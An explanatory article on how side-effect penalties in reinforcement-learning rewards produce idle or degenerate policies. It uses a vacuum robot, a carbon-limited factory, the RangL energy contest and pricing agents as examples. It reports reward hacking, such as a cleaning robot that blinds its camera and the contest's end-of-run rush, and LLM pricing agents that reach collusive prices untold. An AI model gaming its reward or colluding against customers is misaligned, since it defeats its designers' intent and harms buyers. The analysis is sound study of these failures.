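# Side-effect penalties in reward design and the degenerate policies they produce

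## Rewards, penalties and when doing nothing scores best

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as many points as it can. The designer decides what earns points, and often deducts some for side effects. These are changes the program causes that its task did not require, such as emissions or a broken vase. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) describes adding such a penalty as one current practice for making a system's decisions safe. But a program that does nothing emits nothing and breaks nothing, so it loses no points. If the designer offers too few points for useful work, or none, doing nothing scores best, and training will tend to produce a program that does nothing.

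### The basic vocabulary

In a robot vacuum cleaner that learns its own routine, the program that controls the robot is the *agent* and the flat is its environment. At each step the flat is in some *state* (where the robot stands, how full its battery is, where the dust lies), and the agent picks an *action*, such as driving forward, turning, or staying on the charging dock. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a single number called the *reward*. The *reward function* is the rule that produces this number, such as one point per gram of dust. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formal model, the Markov decision process, which combines the states, the actions and the reward function with the probability of moving from one state to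 the next.

The total of the rewards is the *return*. Most designs give later rewards less weight than early ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines the return as the next reward, plus β times the one after it, plus β² times the one after that, and so on, where β is the *discount factor*, which many other texts write as γ. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gram of dust collected three steps later adds about 0.73 points (0.9³). According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an agent with a discount factor of 0 considers only the immediate reward, while an agent with a discount factor of 1 gives all future rewards equal importance. Because the positions of the dust and the chairs are partly random, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over many evenings.

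### The inaction threshold

The robot also knocks into furniture, so its owner changes the reward:

reward = benefit − λ × harm

Benefit is the grams of dust collected, and harm is the number of knocks. The *penalty weight* λ (lambda) is the amount of dust the owner would give up to avoid one knock. In an average evening, a policy π collects B(π) grams of dust and causes H(π) knocks, so its score is B(π) − λH(π). The *null action*, which counts as doing nothing, is staying on the dock. It collects no dust and causes no knocks, so it scores 0 for any λ.

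Any other policy has to beat that zero. If the policy causes some harm, H(π) is positive, and dividing by it gives:

B(π) − λH(π) > 0 exactly when λ < B(π) / H(π)

Each policy therefore has a break-even weight, equal to its ratio of benefit to harm. Once λ exceeds the largest of these ratios, the *inaction threshold* λ*, every working policy scores below zero and doing nothing is best. Some invented figures for the robot, ignoring discounting, show what happens as λ rises toward this threshold.

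| Policy | Dust (g) | Knocks | Ratio | Score at λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sweep | 24 | 12 | 2 | **18** | 12 | −12 | −60 |
| Ordinary sweep | 20 | 5 | 4 | 17.5 | **15** | 5 | −15 |
| Careful sweep | 12 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 10 | **6** | −2 |
| Stay on dock | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

As λ rises, the best policy becomes gentler, as the owner hoped. Above λ = 6, no gentler sweep is available, and the robot stays on its dock.

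Without the benefit term, B(π) is 0 for every policy, so the largest ratio is 0 and any positive λ is above the threshold. The robot stays on its dock whether the penalty per knock is a thousandth of a point or a thousand points, so adjusting the weight cannot help.

*Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ma, Liu and Xia, 2025) restates a 1967 result by Werner Dinkelbach that links ratios to weighted differences. When g is positive, a choice maximises f/g if and only if it maximises f − κg, where κ is the largest attainable ratio. The maximum of that difference is zero. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) applies the result to reinforcement learning, with reward as f and cost as g.

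Dinkelbach's method also finds the threshold. It starts with a weight of 0 and leaves out the dock, whose harm is zero. At that weight the fast sweep scores best, with a ratio of 2, which becomes the next weight. At 2 the ordinary sweep scores best, with a ratio of 4. At 4 the careful sweep scores best, with a ratio of 6. At 6 the best score is zero, so the search stops.

Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, deliberately set a penalty near the point where doing nothing would score best. They trained a small language model to write machine-learning scripts and penalized each script for its running time. The penalty per unit of time was an estimate of the reward per unit of time earned by the scripts that had looked best so far. Given the same time budget, the agent improved on ordinary training by an average of 19.2% across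 20 of the 22 tasks in MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. This heavy penalty does not make idleness attractive, because every action in their model, including waiting, takes some minimum time and is penalized for it.

A large enough penalty weight makes doing nothing score best only if all useful work does some harm. If the robot had a route where it could collect 3 grams without touching anything, no penalty weight would keep it on the dock. Emissions and energy use are awkward to penalise because almost any work causes some of both.

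A high inaction threshold can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose the robot can sweep a small patch around its dock, collecting 1 gram an evening and causing one knock every twenty evenings. This option yields 20 grams per knock, which raises the inaction threshold from 6 to 20. But at weights between about 5.6 and 20, sweeping only the patch scores best, and the rest of the flat stays dirty. This is a *degenerate policy*, one that scores well while delivering almost none or none of what the designer wanted. Full inaction is the extreme case.

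Discounting also changes the threshold. If the robot must take one knock now to reach 10 grams of dust three steps later, the ratio of dust to knocks is 10 without discounting, 7.29 with a discount factor of 0.9, and 1.25 with a factor of 0.5. With a penalty weight of 2, the robot would clean in the first two cases and stay idle in the third.

A designer can rarely know λ* in advance, because it depends on the best available policy, which training is meant to find. Ray, Achiam and Amodei object to fixed penalties in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), partly because a designer cannot check before training which weight will give the desired level of safety. OpenAI illustrates the difficulty with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In a version with invented numbers, each trip earns £10. If the best possible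 driving causes one collision in 10,000 trips, the car does best by staying parked once the fine exceeds £100,000. If the best possible driving is ten times safer, that threshold rises to £1 million. A designer who must set the fine before any car has learned to drive does not know which threshold applies.

### Three routes to inaction

An idle agent can result from quite different mistakes, and the remedy depends on which one the designer made.

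Doing nothing can score best when a reward has penalties but no benefit term. Suppose a robot vacuum's owner deducts one point per knock and gives no points for collecting dust. A careful evening of cleaning with two knocks then scores −2, and an evening on the dock scores 0. Similarly, an agent that runs a factory and is rewarded only for keeping emissions low scores best by closing it, since a closed factory emits nothing. Lambert and colleagues mention an agent in a maze that avoids the task entirely to minimise the time taken. Whether that happens depends on what ends the episode. If the agent loses a point for each step until it gets out, a 30-step route scores −30 and standing still eventually scores worse. If the agent can also give up, quitting after one step scores −1.

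Doing nothing can also score best when the reward does favor work but the penalty outweighs it. At seven points per knock, the careful sweep earns 12 points for dust and loses 14 for knocks, so its total of −2 is worse than the zero for staying in the dock. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for output and penalized by λ times the mass of waste released. With a high λ, the plant does not operate. Lowering λ gets it running, but it may then release toxic waste, because the penalty still depends only on the waste's mass.

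In the remaining case, the reward is sound but training fails. At λ = 3 the careful sweep scores 6 points, but an untrained robot might collect 5 grams and hit the furniture 20 times, scoring −55. If a few such evenings train the robot to stay on its dock, it will never get the practice it needs to score 6, because reinforcement learning relies on data from the agent's own actions. Ray and colleagues warn that an agent may fail to learn anything if the penalty is too severe. Temporarily lowering λ might help, but so might better exploration (making the agent keep trying actions that have gone badly so far) or starting from a policy that already cleans tolerably.

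A simple check is to write a basic working policy by hand and score it with the reward function. If it scores above zero, some work already earns more reward than doing nothing, and the fault lies in the training. A score below zero is weaker evidence, since a better policy might still score above zero, but it is a good reason to examine the reward first.

### How the worry entered AI safety

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed negative side effects among five research problems about accidents with machine learning. They worried about an agent that does too much, such as a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room when a vase of water stands in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over. A designer can penalise breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or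 damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every such harm. They therefore discussed an *impact penalty*, a general penalty for changing the environment, and noted that earlier writing had discussed the idea informally as "low impact agents".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges that a side-effect penalty could be too strong. The penalty is meant to make the agent prefer less disruptive ways of reaching its goal, or to give it a limited "budget" of impact, rather than to prevent all impact. The simplest version penalizes any difference between the present state and the starting state. The paper rejects this version because the agent would then resist changes that came from nature or from other people. It next suggests comparing the future under the agent's policy with the future if the agent had stayed passive, which leaves open what counts as passive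 and how to measure the difference.

The paper also describes a case similar to the idle robot, under the separate heading of reward hacking. A cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any messes might simply close its eyes, because a penalty on visible dirt falls to zero when the camera is off as well as when the floor is clean.

### When doing nothing does harm

The null action has been harmless so far, as it is for a vacuum cleaner on its dock, but it can also cause harm. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a heavy box is far from passive if it suddenly stops what it is doing. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing likely ends in a crash. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small test environments for safety problems, describes comparing an agent's effects with inaction as intuitive and easy to specify, but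 problematic when inaction leads to an undesirable outcome.

The designer chooses to give the null action a score of zero, even if only by leaving something out of the reward. An idle power station burns no fuel, but it leaves homes dark. If the reward counts only emissions, idling scores zero, the highest possible score. Suppose running the station emits 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day and supplies 50,000 homes. If the designer subtracts λ points for each tonne emitted and one point for each dark home, idling scores −50,000 and running scores −400λ, so idling scores higher only if λ exceeds 125.

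The general formula follows in the same way as before. Let B₀ and H₀ be the benefit and harm of the null action. The threshold is the largest value of

(B(π) − B₀) / (H(π) − H₀)

over the policies that cause more harm than the null action does. If some policy brings more benefit than idling and causes no more harm, no penalty weight makes idling best.

Whether inaction is a failure depends on what the designer wanted. A garden sprinkler should stay off through a wet week. If it also stays off through a drought because its reward function penalizes water use and gives no reward for keeping plants alive, the fault is *reward misspecification*, a mismatch between what the reward function ranks highest and what its designer wanted. The sprinkler scores zero in both cases, which is the highest score possible, so an owner who monitors only the score will not notice the problem until the plants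 die.

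## A factory rewarded for low emissions, for profit, or for profit under a carbon limit

A factory can cut its emissions by switching to cleaner energy or by producing less, even nothing. The reward determines which option scores best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* simulates a factory with a carbon limit, using a model small enough to solve exactly.

Each day the agent observes how many units are in stock, from 0 to 8, and whether demand is in a low or a high phase. The phase changes at random, with odds that depend on the current phase. The agent then chooses how many units to make, from 0 to 3, and which energy to use. Dirty energy costs 2 per unit and emits 3.0 tons of carbon dioxide. Clean energy costs 5 per unit and emits 0.5 tons. Each sale brings in 10, and each unit left at the end of the day costs 1 to store:

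profit = 10 × units sold − energy cost − units left in stock

The discount factor is 0.95, so a steady profit of 1 a day adds up to 20. The study discounts emissions in the same way, so a steady ton a day counts as 20 tons.

### Low emissions as the whole reward

If the reward is minus the day's emissions, it has no benefit term, so making nothing scores best. Clean energy doesn't change this, because a unit made with it scores −0.5 and an idle day scores 0.

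### A price on each ton

The designer can instead reward profit and subtract λ for each ton emitted. Since profit is in money, λ is now an *emissions price*, an amount of money per ton. The main thresholds are easy to find if we ignore storage costs and assume that every unit sells on the day the factory makes it. Each unit then scores:

dirty energy: 10 − 2 − 3λ = 8 − 3λ

clean energy: 10 − 5 − 0.5λ = 5 − 0.5λ

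| Emissions price λ | Dirty unit | Clean unit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **8** | 5 | Dirty |
| 1 | **5** | 4.5 | Dirty |
| 1.2 | **4.4** | **4.4** | Either |
| 2 | 2 | **4** | Clean |
| 5 | −7 | **2.5** | Clean |
| 12 | −28 | −1 | Make nothing |

Clean energy costs 3 more per unit than dirty energy but cuts emissions by 2.5 tons, so it scores better once λ exceeds 3/2.5, or 1.2. At λ = 10, the penalty on a clean unit, 0.5λ, equals its profit of 5. The factory therefore runs on dirty energy when λ is below 1.2 and on clean energy when λ is between 1.2 and 10. Above 10, its inaction threshold, it makes nothing.

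If the factory had no clean energy, it would stop producing at λ = 8/3, or about 2.67, but with the clean option it would still produce at λ = 5. So a designer whose penalty has shut down production may be able to fix this by giving the agent a cleaner way to work, without changing the reward.

Storage and random demand don't change the switching price of 1.2. Sales and storage costs depend on how many units the factory makes, not on which energy it uses, so switching a unit to clean energy always costs 3 and saves 2.5 tons. Storage and random demand do affect when production stops. A unit that waits one day for a buyer brings in 9.5 after discounting and costs 1 to store. If made with clean energy, it earns 3.5 before the charge for emissions, so it is no longer profitable once λ reaches 7. As the price rises, the factory first stops producing for stock and later stops producing altogether.

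Albrecher and Muler (2026), in *Optimal Abatement Schedules for Excess Carbon Emissions Towards a Net-Zero Target*, similarly define a company's payoff from each unit of emissions as the net profit from that unit minus the carbon tax, and they assume that the difference is positive. The factory's profit per ton is 8/3 with dirty energy and 10 with clean energy, which are the two prices at which production stops.

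### A limit on the total

The designer can also leave emissions out of the reward and set an *emissions budget*, a fixed limit on the total. The usual formal model is a *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds one or more costs to an ordinary Markov decision process, each with its own limit. For the factory, the problem is to choose the policy that will

maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

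while keeping the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … at or below d

where r is each day's profit, c is each day's emissions, γ is the discount factor and d is the budget. The limit excludes every policy that emits too much, and profit alone ranks the rest. Making nothing always respects the limit, but it earns nothing from production, so any profitable policy within the limit beats it.

The study set the budget at 31.35 tons, which is 30% of what the factory would emit if it maximised profit with no limit. Without the limit, it would emit about 104.5 tons by making about 34.8 units at 3 tons each (all totals here are discounted). Making all of them with clean energy would emit only 17.4 tons, so the factory could meet the budget without cutting output by making about 5.6 units with dirty energy and the other 29.3 with clean. Switching costs 3 per unit, so profit would fall by about 88,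 from 273 to about 185. The exact optimum is 186.4, so the best response to the limit is almost entirely to switch energy, with very little lost production.

This kind of limit applies to the average over many runs, so a single run can exceed it. *Green SARC* (2026), which proposes spending and carbon controls for AI agents, reports that agents still exceed a budget most of the time when a penalty is tuned to meet it on average. It therefore adds checks outside the reward, including one that blocks any action predicted to exceed the remaining budget. Discounting also loosens the factory's limit, because a ton emitted two weeks from now counts as only about half a ton.

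### How training finds the price

Standard reinforcement learning maximises one number, so it cannot use a separate limit directly. A common solution is to turn the limit into a price and adjust that price during training. The adjustable price is called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Set λ to 0 and train the agent on profit − λ × emissions.
2. Estimate the emissions of the current policy and subtract the budget.
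3. Multiply the difference by a small step size η and add the result to λ. If λ would fall below zero, set it to zero.
4. Continue training with the new λ, and return to step 2.

As a formula:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (emissions − budget))

The price rises while the factory exceeds its budget and falls while the factory is under it. The table below shows five rounds with an invented step size of 0.01, assuming that output stays at 34.8 units and that the agent finds the best policy in every round.

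| Round | λ | Best energy | Emissions | Emissions − budget | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Dirty | 104.5 | +73.2 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.73 | Dirty | 104.5 | +73.2 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 1.46 | Clean | 17.4 | −13.9 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 1.32 | Clean | 17.4 | −13.9 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.18 | Dirty | 104.5 | +73.2 | 1.92 |

The multiplier keeps crossing 1.2, the *shadow price* of this budget. This is the emissions price at which a profit-maximising factory would just meet the budget, and also the extra profit that one more ton of budget would allow. With an extra ton, the factory could move 0.4 units from clean energy back to dirty and save 3 on each, for a total of 1.2. The study's exact solution also gives a shadow price of 1.20.

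A multiplier can recover from a mistake that would be permanent with a fixed penalty. If λ were fixed at 12, the factory would stay closed. If a multiplier overshot to 12, the factory would also close, but its emissions would then be below the budget, so each update would lower λ until the profit from production exceeded the penalty again.

The multiplier's step size still matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy breaks the limit if the multiplier reacts too slowly and becomes too cautious if it reacts too aggressively. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such instability as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier.

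The survey tested the procedure by training ten Q-learning agents with the multiplier and ten on profit alone. Q-learning estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Method | Profit | Emissions | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum under the budget | 186.4 | 31.35 | 1.20 |
| Q-learning on profit alone | 257.8 ± 3.2 | 99.08 ± 2.62 | none |
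| Q-learning with a multiplier | 178.4 ± 4.0 | 28.44 ± 3.60 | 1.40 |

With the multiplier, the agents met the budget on average and earned about 96% of the best possible profit. Each test run ended after 100 days, which lowered the measured return by one or two percent and accounts for part of the shortfall. The multiplier rose from zero and settled near 1.40 with almost no overshoot.

That is about 17% above the shadow price. At 1.40, the best policy uses only clean energy and emits at most 17.4 tons. The learned policies averaged 28.44 tons, so they were presumably still using dirty energy in some states. A clean unit scores only 0.5 more than a dirty one at 1.40, and a learner could easily miss such a small difference in noisy data. The standard error of 3.60 across ten runs implies a standard deviation of about 11 tons, so some of the agents probably exceeded the budget.

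### Why the best policy mixes dirty and clean energy

No fixed price reliably produces the emissions the budget allows. Just below 1.2, the factory uses only dirty energy and emits far more than 31.35 tons. Just above 1.2, it uses only clean energy and emits far less. At exactly 1.2, both kinds of unit score 4.4, so every mixture scores the same and the agent has no reason to choose the one that meets the budget.

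The exact optimum meets the budget by randomising between dirty and clean energy in one state, with odds that bring expected emissions to 31.35 tons. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an agent with K limits on long-run averages never needs to randomise in more than K states, so one state is enough for a single carbon limit. The Q-learning agents did not randomise, which may account for some of their lost profit.

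*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a smaller example of the same problem. The task is to minimize cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) below a limit between 0 and 1. If a designer replaces the limit with a penalty of c × sin(x), no value of c gives a result at the limit. Any c below 1 pushes sin(x) up to 1, and any c above 1 pushes it down to 0.

Ramirez and colleagues also object to fixed penalties on practical grounds. In one case, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs. They also argue that a penalty makes it easier to weaken a requirement quietly, because lowering λ can look like routine tuning, while raising a factory's limit from 31 tons to 40 is an obvious concession. Their criticism is about non-negotiable requirements, and they accept that penalties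 may suit soft preferences.

A multiplier does not fully solve the problem if training stops at a single value of λ. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) shows that the right multiplier gives the correct value for the best reward attainable within the limits, but that multiplier does not always give a policy that achieves this reward. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a third place. No fixed weighting of the three goals produces the required behaviour, although choosing at random between the available moves does.

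Their remedy is to train a policy that takes the current λ as an input and to keep updating λ while the agent runs. In the five-round example, a factory run this way would use dirty energy in about one round in six, and its average emissions would match the budget. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this method meets the limits in the long run and any loss of reward is at most proportional to the step size.

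Limits can lead to inaction too. In the survey's other example, an owner decides when to replace an engine, with a limit on how often. Replacing every worn engine would exceed the limit, so the best policy without randomisation is never to replace one, which earns 3.45. A randomised policy that replaces a worn engine 41% of the time stays within the limit and earns 4.67.

Albrecher and Muler describe another case, in which a company also receives a reward for as long as some of its carbon budget remains. In an earlier version of the problem, which they attribute to Albrecher and Zhu, the best strategy was to emit nothing when the remaining budget was below a certain level and to emit at the maximum rate above it.

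### Charging for the harm

So far λ has been a way to reach a target that someone else chose. Economists have a separate argument for what the price should be. Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, distinguished what an investment yields to the investor from what it yields to society. Factory smoke in large towns damaged buildings and vegetables and forced people to spend more on laundry and artificial light, but the factory owner paid for none of this. Pigou proposed that the state correct such gaps with taxes on harmful activities and subsidies for beneficial ones. A tax equal to the harm is now called a *Pigouvian tax*.

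The equivalent in a reward function is to set λ to the monetary value of the harm that a ton does, so that the agent can weigh harm against profit. This also helps to show whether inaction is a mistake. If a ton does 2 worth of harm, a clean unit earns 5 and does 1 worth of harm, so the factory should run. If a ton does 12 worth of harm, the same unit does 6, which is more than it earns, so the factory should close. An idle factory at λ = 12 is therefore a failure only if the designer has overestimated the harm.

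A wrong price reduces the net benefit only if it changes what the factory does. Suppose the true harm is 2 per ton. In the simplified model, any price between 1.2 and 10 leads to clean production, with a net benefit of 4 per unit, so a price of 9 works as well as the correct price of 2. A price of 1 leads to dirty production, where each unit earns 8 but does 6 worth of harm, so the net benefit falls to 2. A price of 11 closes the factory, which reduces the net benefit to zero.

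All this assumes that profit is a good measure of what the factory contributes, and it can be a poor one.

### When a limit is safer than a price

If a regulator knows all the costs and benefits, a price on emissions and a limit on them can achieve the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked which is better when the regulator is uncertain about costs. A price sets what the factory pays for each ton but leaves its total emissions uncertain, while a limit sets the emissions but leaves the cost of achieving them uncertain.

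Weitzman treats the thing to be regulated as a good, such as clean air, and derives an approximate formula for the advantage of a price over a limit:

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here σ² measures the uncertainty about marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit of clean air. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises as the air gets cleaner. B″ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes, which is negative because each further improvement is worth less than the last. A price is better when costs curve more sharply than benefits, which makes Δ positive, and a limit is better when benefits curve more sharply. One of Weitzman's examples of sharply curved benefits is a river near the pollution level that makes it unfit for swimming.

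A limit suits this factory better than a price because its marginal cost of cutting emissions is flat over a wide range. Switching to clean energy avoids about 87 tons, at a cost of 1.2 per ton. Weitzman notes that when marginal cost is this flat, the smallest miscalculation can lead to much more or much less than the regulator intended. Suppose a designer sets a price of 1.25 per ton to make the factory switch, but clean energy turns out to cost 5.2 per unit instead of 5. The switching price is then 1.28, so the factory stays on dirty energy and emits 104.5 tons instead of 17.4. Under the budget of 31.35 tons, the same mistake would leave emissions unchanged and reduce profit by about 6.

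A limit can also cost far more in profit than the harm it prevents. Suppose each ton does 1 worth of harm, however many tons there are, and clean energy turns out to be unavailable. To stay within 31.35 tons, the factory would have to give up about 24 of its 35 units, losing about 195 in profit to prevent about 73 worth of harm. A price of 1 per ton would have kept it running. Prices also have an advantage when there are many independent producers, because those that can cut emissions cheaply will cut the most, and the regulator does not need to know which ones they are.

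Weitzman's comparison applies when the regulator must live with a decision for some time. If the regulator could revise it continually and producers responded at once, these considerations would not affect the choice between a price and a limit. Training in a simulator comes close to this, since the algorithm can correct λ after every round. If the designer then fixes λ and the cost of clean energy changes, retraining with the old λ could produce a factory that emits several times its budget or one that makes nothing.

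## Profit as the reward: a UK energy planning contest and simulated shops

In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute hosted a contest to plan Britain's energy supply up to 2050, the UK's target year for net zero carbon emissions. The reward, similar to the factory's, was profit minus a price on emissions, plus a bonus for jobs. *RangL* (Zobernig, Saldanha and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules and the three winning entries.

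Each run has 20 steps, one for each year from 2031 to 2050. Every year the agent decides how much to build of three technologies: offshore wind, blue hydrogen and green hydrogen. Blue hydrogen comes from natural gas, with equipment that captures the carbon. Green hydrogen comes from splitting water with renewable electricity. A full plan therefore consists of 60 numbers, each between zero and a yearly maximum. The reward for each year is:

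reward = revenue − capital cost − operating cost − decommissioning cost − CO₂ cost + t × new jobs

Revenue is the energy sector's income. The capital cost covers construction, the operating cost covers running what the agent has built so far, and the decommissioning cost covers dismantling old infrastructure. The CO₂ cost is a charge for emissions. "New jobs" is the change in employment since the year before. The year index t runs from 0 in 2031 to 19 in 2050. The agent maximises the undiscounted total over the 20 years.

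The organisers added the jobs term deliberately. The contest grew out of an industry study with three scenarios, and the one with the least investment would leave 113,000 jobs in the sector, down from 140,000 at the time. RangL's *Engineering the reward function* explains that the shift to zero-carbon technologies can raise employment in the long term, but that job numbers also need managing in the short and medium term.

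### Why building nothing loses

An agent that builds nothing avoids construction costs but gives up the revenue from new plant. The existing energy system also keeps emitting, so the CO₂ cost stays high. RangL's *Building an environment* explains that building earlier cuts lifetime emissions but generally costs more.

A high enough emissions price stopped production in the factory, but in the UK energy planning contest a higher carbon price makes inaction less attractive, because a country that stops building wind farms still burns gas.

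In a later version of its method, Epsilon-Greedy, one of the winning teams, started from the plan that builds nothing, with all 60 numbers set to zero. The team then worked backward from 2050 to 2031, changing one number at a time to whatever value gave the highest average reward over 100 simulated runs. If no single investment had improved on building nothing, the search would have stayed at zero. It ended with a total reward of about 3.05 million, which the team considered a very good solution.

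### What won

The other two winners used different methods. VUltures began with a fixed plan and tried 120 small changes at each step, each adding or removing a little of one technology in one year, and kept the best. Lanterne Rouge trained a neural network to choose all 60 numbers at once. The three teams still reached very similar scores with similar plans. This suggests they had found the best plan available, although Zobernig and colleagues note that all three may have found the same local maximum.

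In each year, the winning plans built either as much of a technology as the rules allowed or none of it. A likely reason is that each extra unit of capacity changes the reward by about the same amount, so if the first unit is worth building, the last is too. The factory jumped from dirty to clean energy at a price of 1.2 for the same reason.

The plans also relied heavily on blue hydrogen and used much less of the other two technologies. The experts behind the original study had chosen different mixes for their scenarios: Breeze combined offshore wind with natural gas and carbon capture, Gale had more wind and both kinds of hydrogen, and Storm had the most wind, with green hydrogen. Zobernig and colleagues write that relying on blue hydrogen made sense given the assumed costs and emissions.

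So either the experts missed a cheaper route or the reward left out something they cared about, and the contest results don't show which. The missing factor may be dependence on natural gas. The agent maximises average reward, so a plan that does badly whenever gas is expensive gets no extra penalty for that risk. Zobernig and colleagues cite the swings in energy prices between summer 2021 and early 2022 as a reason to simulate larger shocks.

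### The rush to build in 2050

In the last year, all three winning teams abandoned this pattern and invested fully in every technology. Zobernig and colleagues report this "last-round effect" without explaining it. The explanation that follows is an inference from the reward formula, and nobody has tested it by changing the reward.

The jobs term is the change in employment multiplied by t. A job therefore adds t points in the year it appears and subtracts a larger number in the year after it ends, because t rises by one each year.

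| Job lasts | Points when it appears | Points when it ends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 to 2050 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 2040 only | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| 2045 to 2050 | +14 | none | +14 |
| 2050 only | +19 | none | **+19** |

A job that lasts all 20 years earns nothing, while a job that exists only in 2050 earns 19 points, because the layoff would come in 2051 and the simulation has ended by then. Adding up the jobs term over the whole run gives:

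total = 19 × (jobs in 2050) − (jobs in 2031 + jobs in 2032 + … + jobs in 2049)

On its own, this term favours as few jobs as possible until 2049 and as many as possible in 2050, which is close to the opposite of managing employment in the short and medium term.

The money terms give little reason for a rush in 2050. The agent pays the whole construction cost that year and has at most one year to earn it back. If one year were enough, building earlier would usually have been more profitable, yet the teams had built little wind or green hydrogen before then. Cheaper construction in later years might explain part of the rush, but the jobs term gives the clearest reason to build in the final year specifically.

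Leaving out the years after 2050 can also stop construction too early. Suppose a wind farm costs 100 to build and earns 10 a year for 25 years. Built in 2031, it earns 200 by the end of 2050, for a profit of 100. Built in 2045, it earns only 60 by then and scores −40, even though its lifetime profit would be 150. With only these terms in the reward, the agent would stop building wind farms in the early 2040s. A fixed end date can therefore lead to inaction if it cuts off benefits, or to a last-minute rush if it cuts off costs.

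A designer can correct the wind farm's score by crediting the agent with the value of whatever is still standing at the end. The farm from 2045 has 19 years left, worth 190, which raises its score from −40 to 150. For employment, the simplest fix is to reward the number of jobs each year, so that a 20-year job earns 20 times as much as a one-year job.

### Pricing programs that keep prices high

The contest's designers put a price on carbon because the contest was about carbon. A program that sets a shop's prices usually has a simpler goal, the shop's profit, and customers' losses from higher prices are not deducted from it.

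Economists study such programs in a model called Bertrand competition, where sellers choose prices and customers choose sellers. If the goods are identical, customers buy the cheapest, so each seller gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to cost. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that Q-learning programs could learn to keep prices above this competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes this result as background to work on language models.

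A small invented example shows why profit can favour this. Two machines sell water that costs $1 a bottle, and ten customers a day buy from the cheaper machine or split evenly if the prices match. If both charge $2, each makes $5 a day. If one cuts its price to $1.90, it sells all ten bottles and makes $9. But if the other then retaliates and both end up at $1.10, each makes only $0.50 a day from then on. With a discount factor of γ, keeping the price high is better when:

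5 / (1 − γ) > 9 + 0.5γ / (1 − γ)

This holds when γ is above about 0.47. At γ = 0.95, keeping the price at $2 is worth $100, compared with $18.50 for undercutting. Customers pay $20 a day at the high price and $11 at the low one, and the extra $9 enters the sellers' rewards only as income. On the last day of a run, no price war can follow, so undercutting is profitable again.

Whether a program finds and keeps such an arrangement depends on how it learns. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, summarise later work in which the Q-learning results depended on how the programs explore, how the market works and whether both sellers use the same algorithm. They also ran a tournament of seven standard learning algorithms selling identical goods. After ten million periods, prices in 25 of the 28 pairings were near the competitive level.

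Language models reach high prices much faster. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that LLM pricing agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small, seemingly innocent changes to the prompt's wording substantially changed how high the prices went. Concern about price wars, which also favours the $2 price in the example, contributed to the high prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents choosing how much of several goods to sell divided the market between them.

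Bichler and colleagues then showed that the outcome depends on details unrelated to the goal. In one setup, the language model received the full record of recent prices, including its rival's, and set a single price every period. Two such agents kept prices high even when customers bought only from the cheapest seller. In another, the model received a summary of past results and chose a set of probabilities over possible prices every 25 periods. Two agents of this kind moved toward the competitive price. When the researchers paired one agent of each kind, the agent that set single prices could hold a high price while the other learned to sell just below it, and both could stay above cost.

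Agents seeking profit ended up at both high and low prices, so a profit reward does not guarantee collusion. But it does nothing to discourage collusion when the agents find a way to sustain it.

### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives language models a simulated business to run. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the first version, in which agents ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee for a vending machine. The main problem at that time was competence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant messages.

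Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent starts with $500 and has one year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and handles complaints. The suppliers may overcharge it, deliver late or go out of business. According to the prompt, the operators will judge the agent "solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

Doing nothing scores badly here. The machine costs $2 a day, so an idle agent runs out of money after 250 days, and the run ends early once the agent has failed to pay for more than ten days in a row. The daily fee counts against the null action, much as continuing emissions do in the energy contest.

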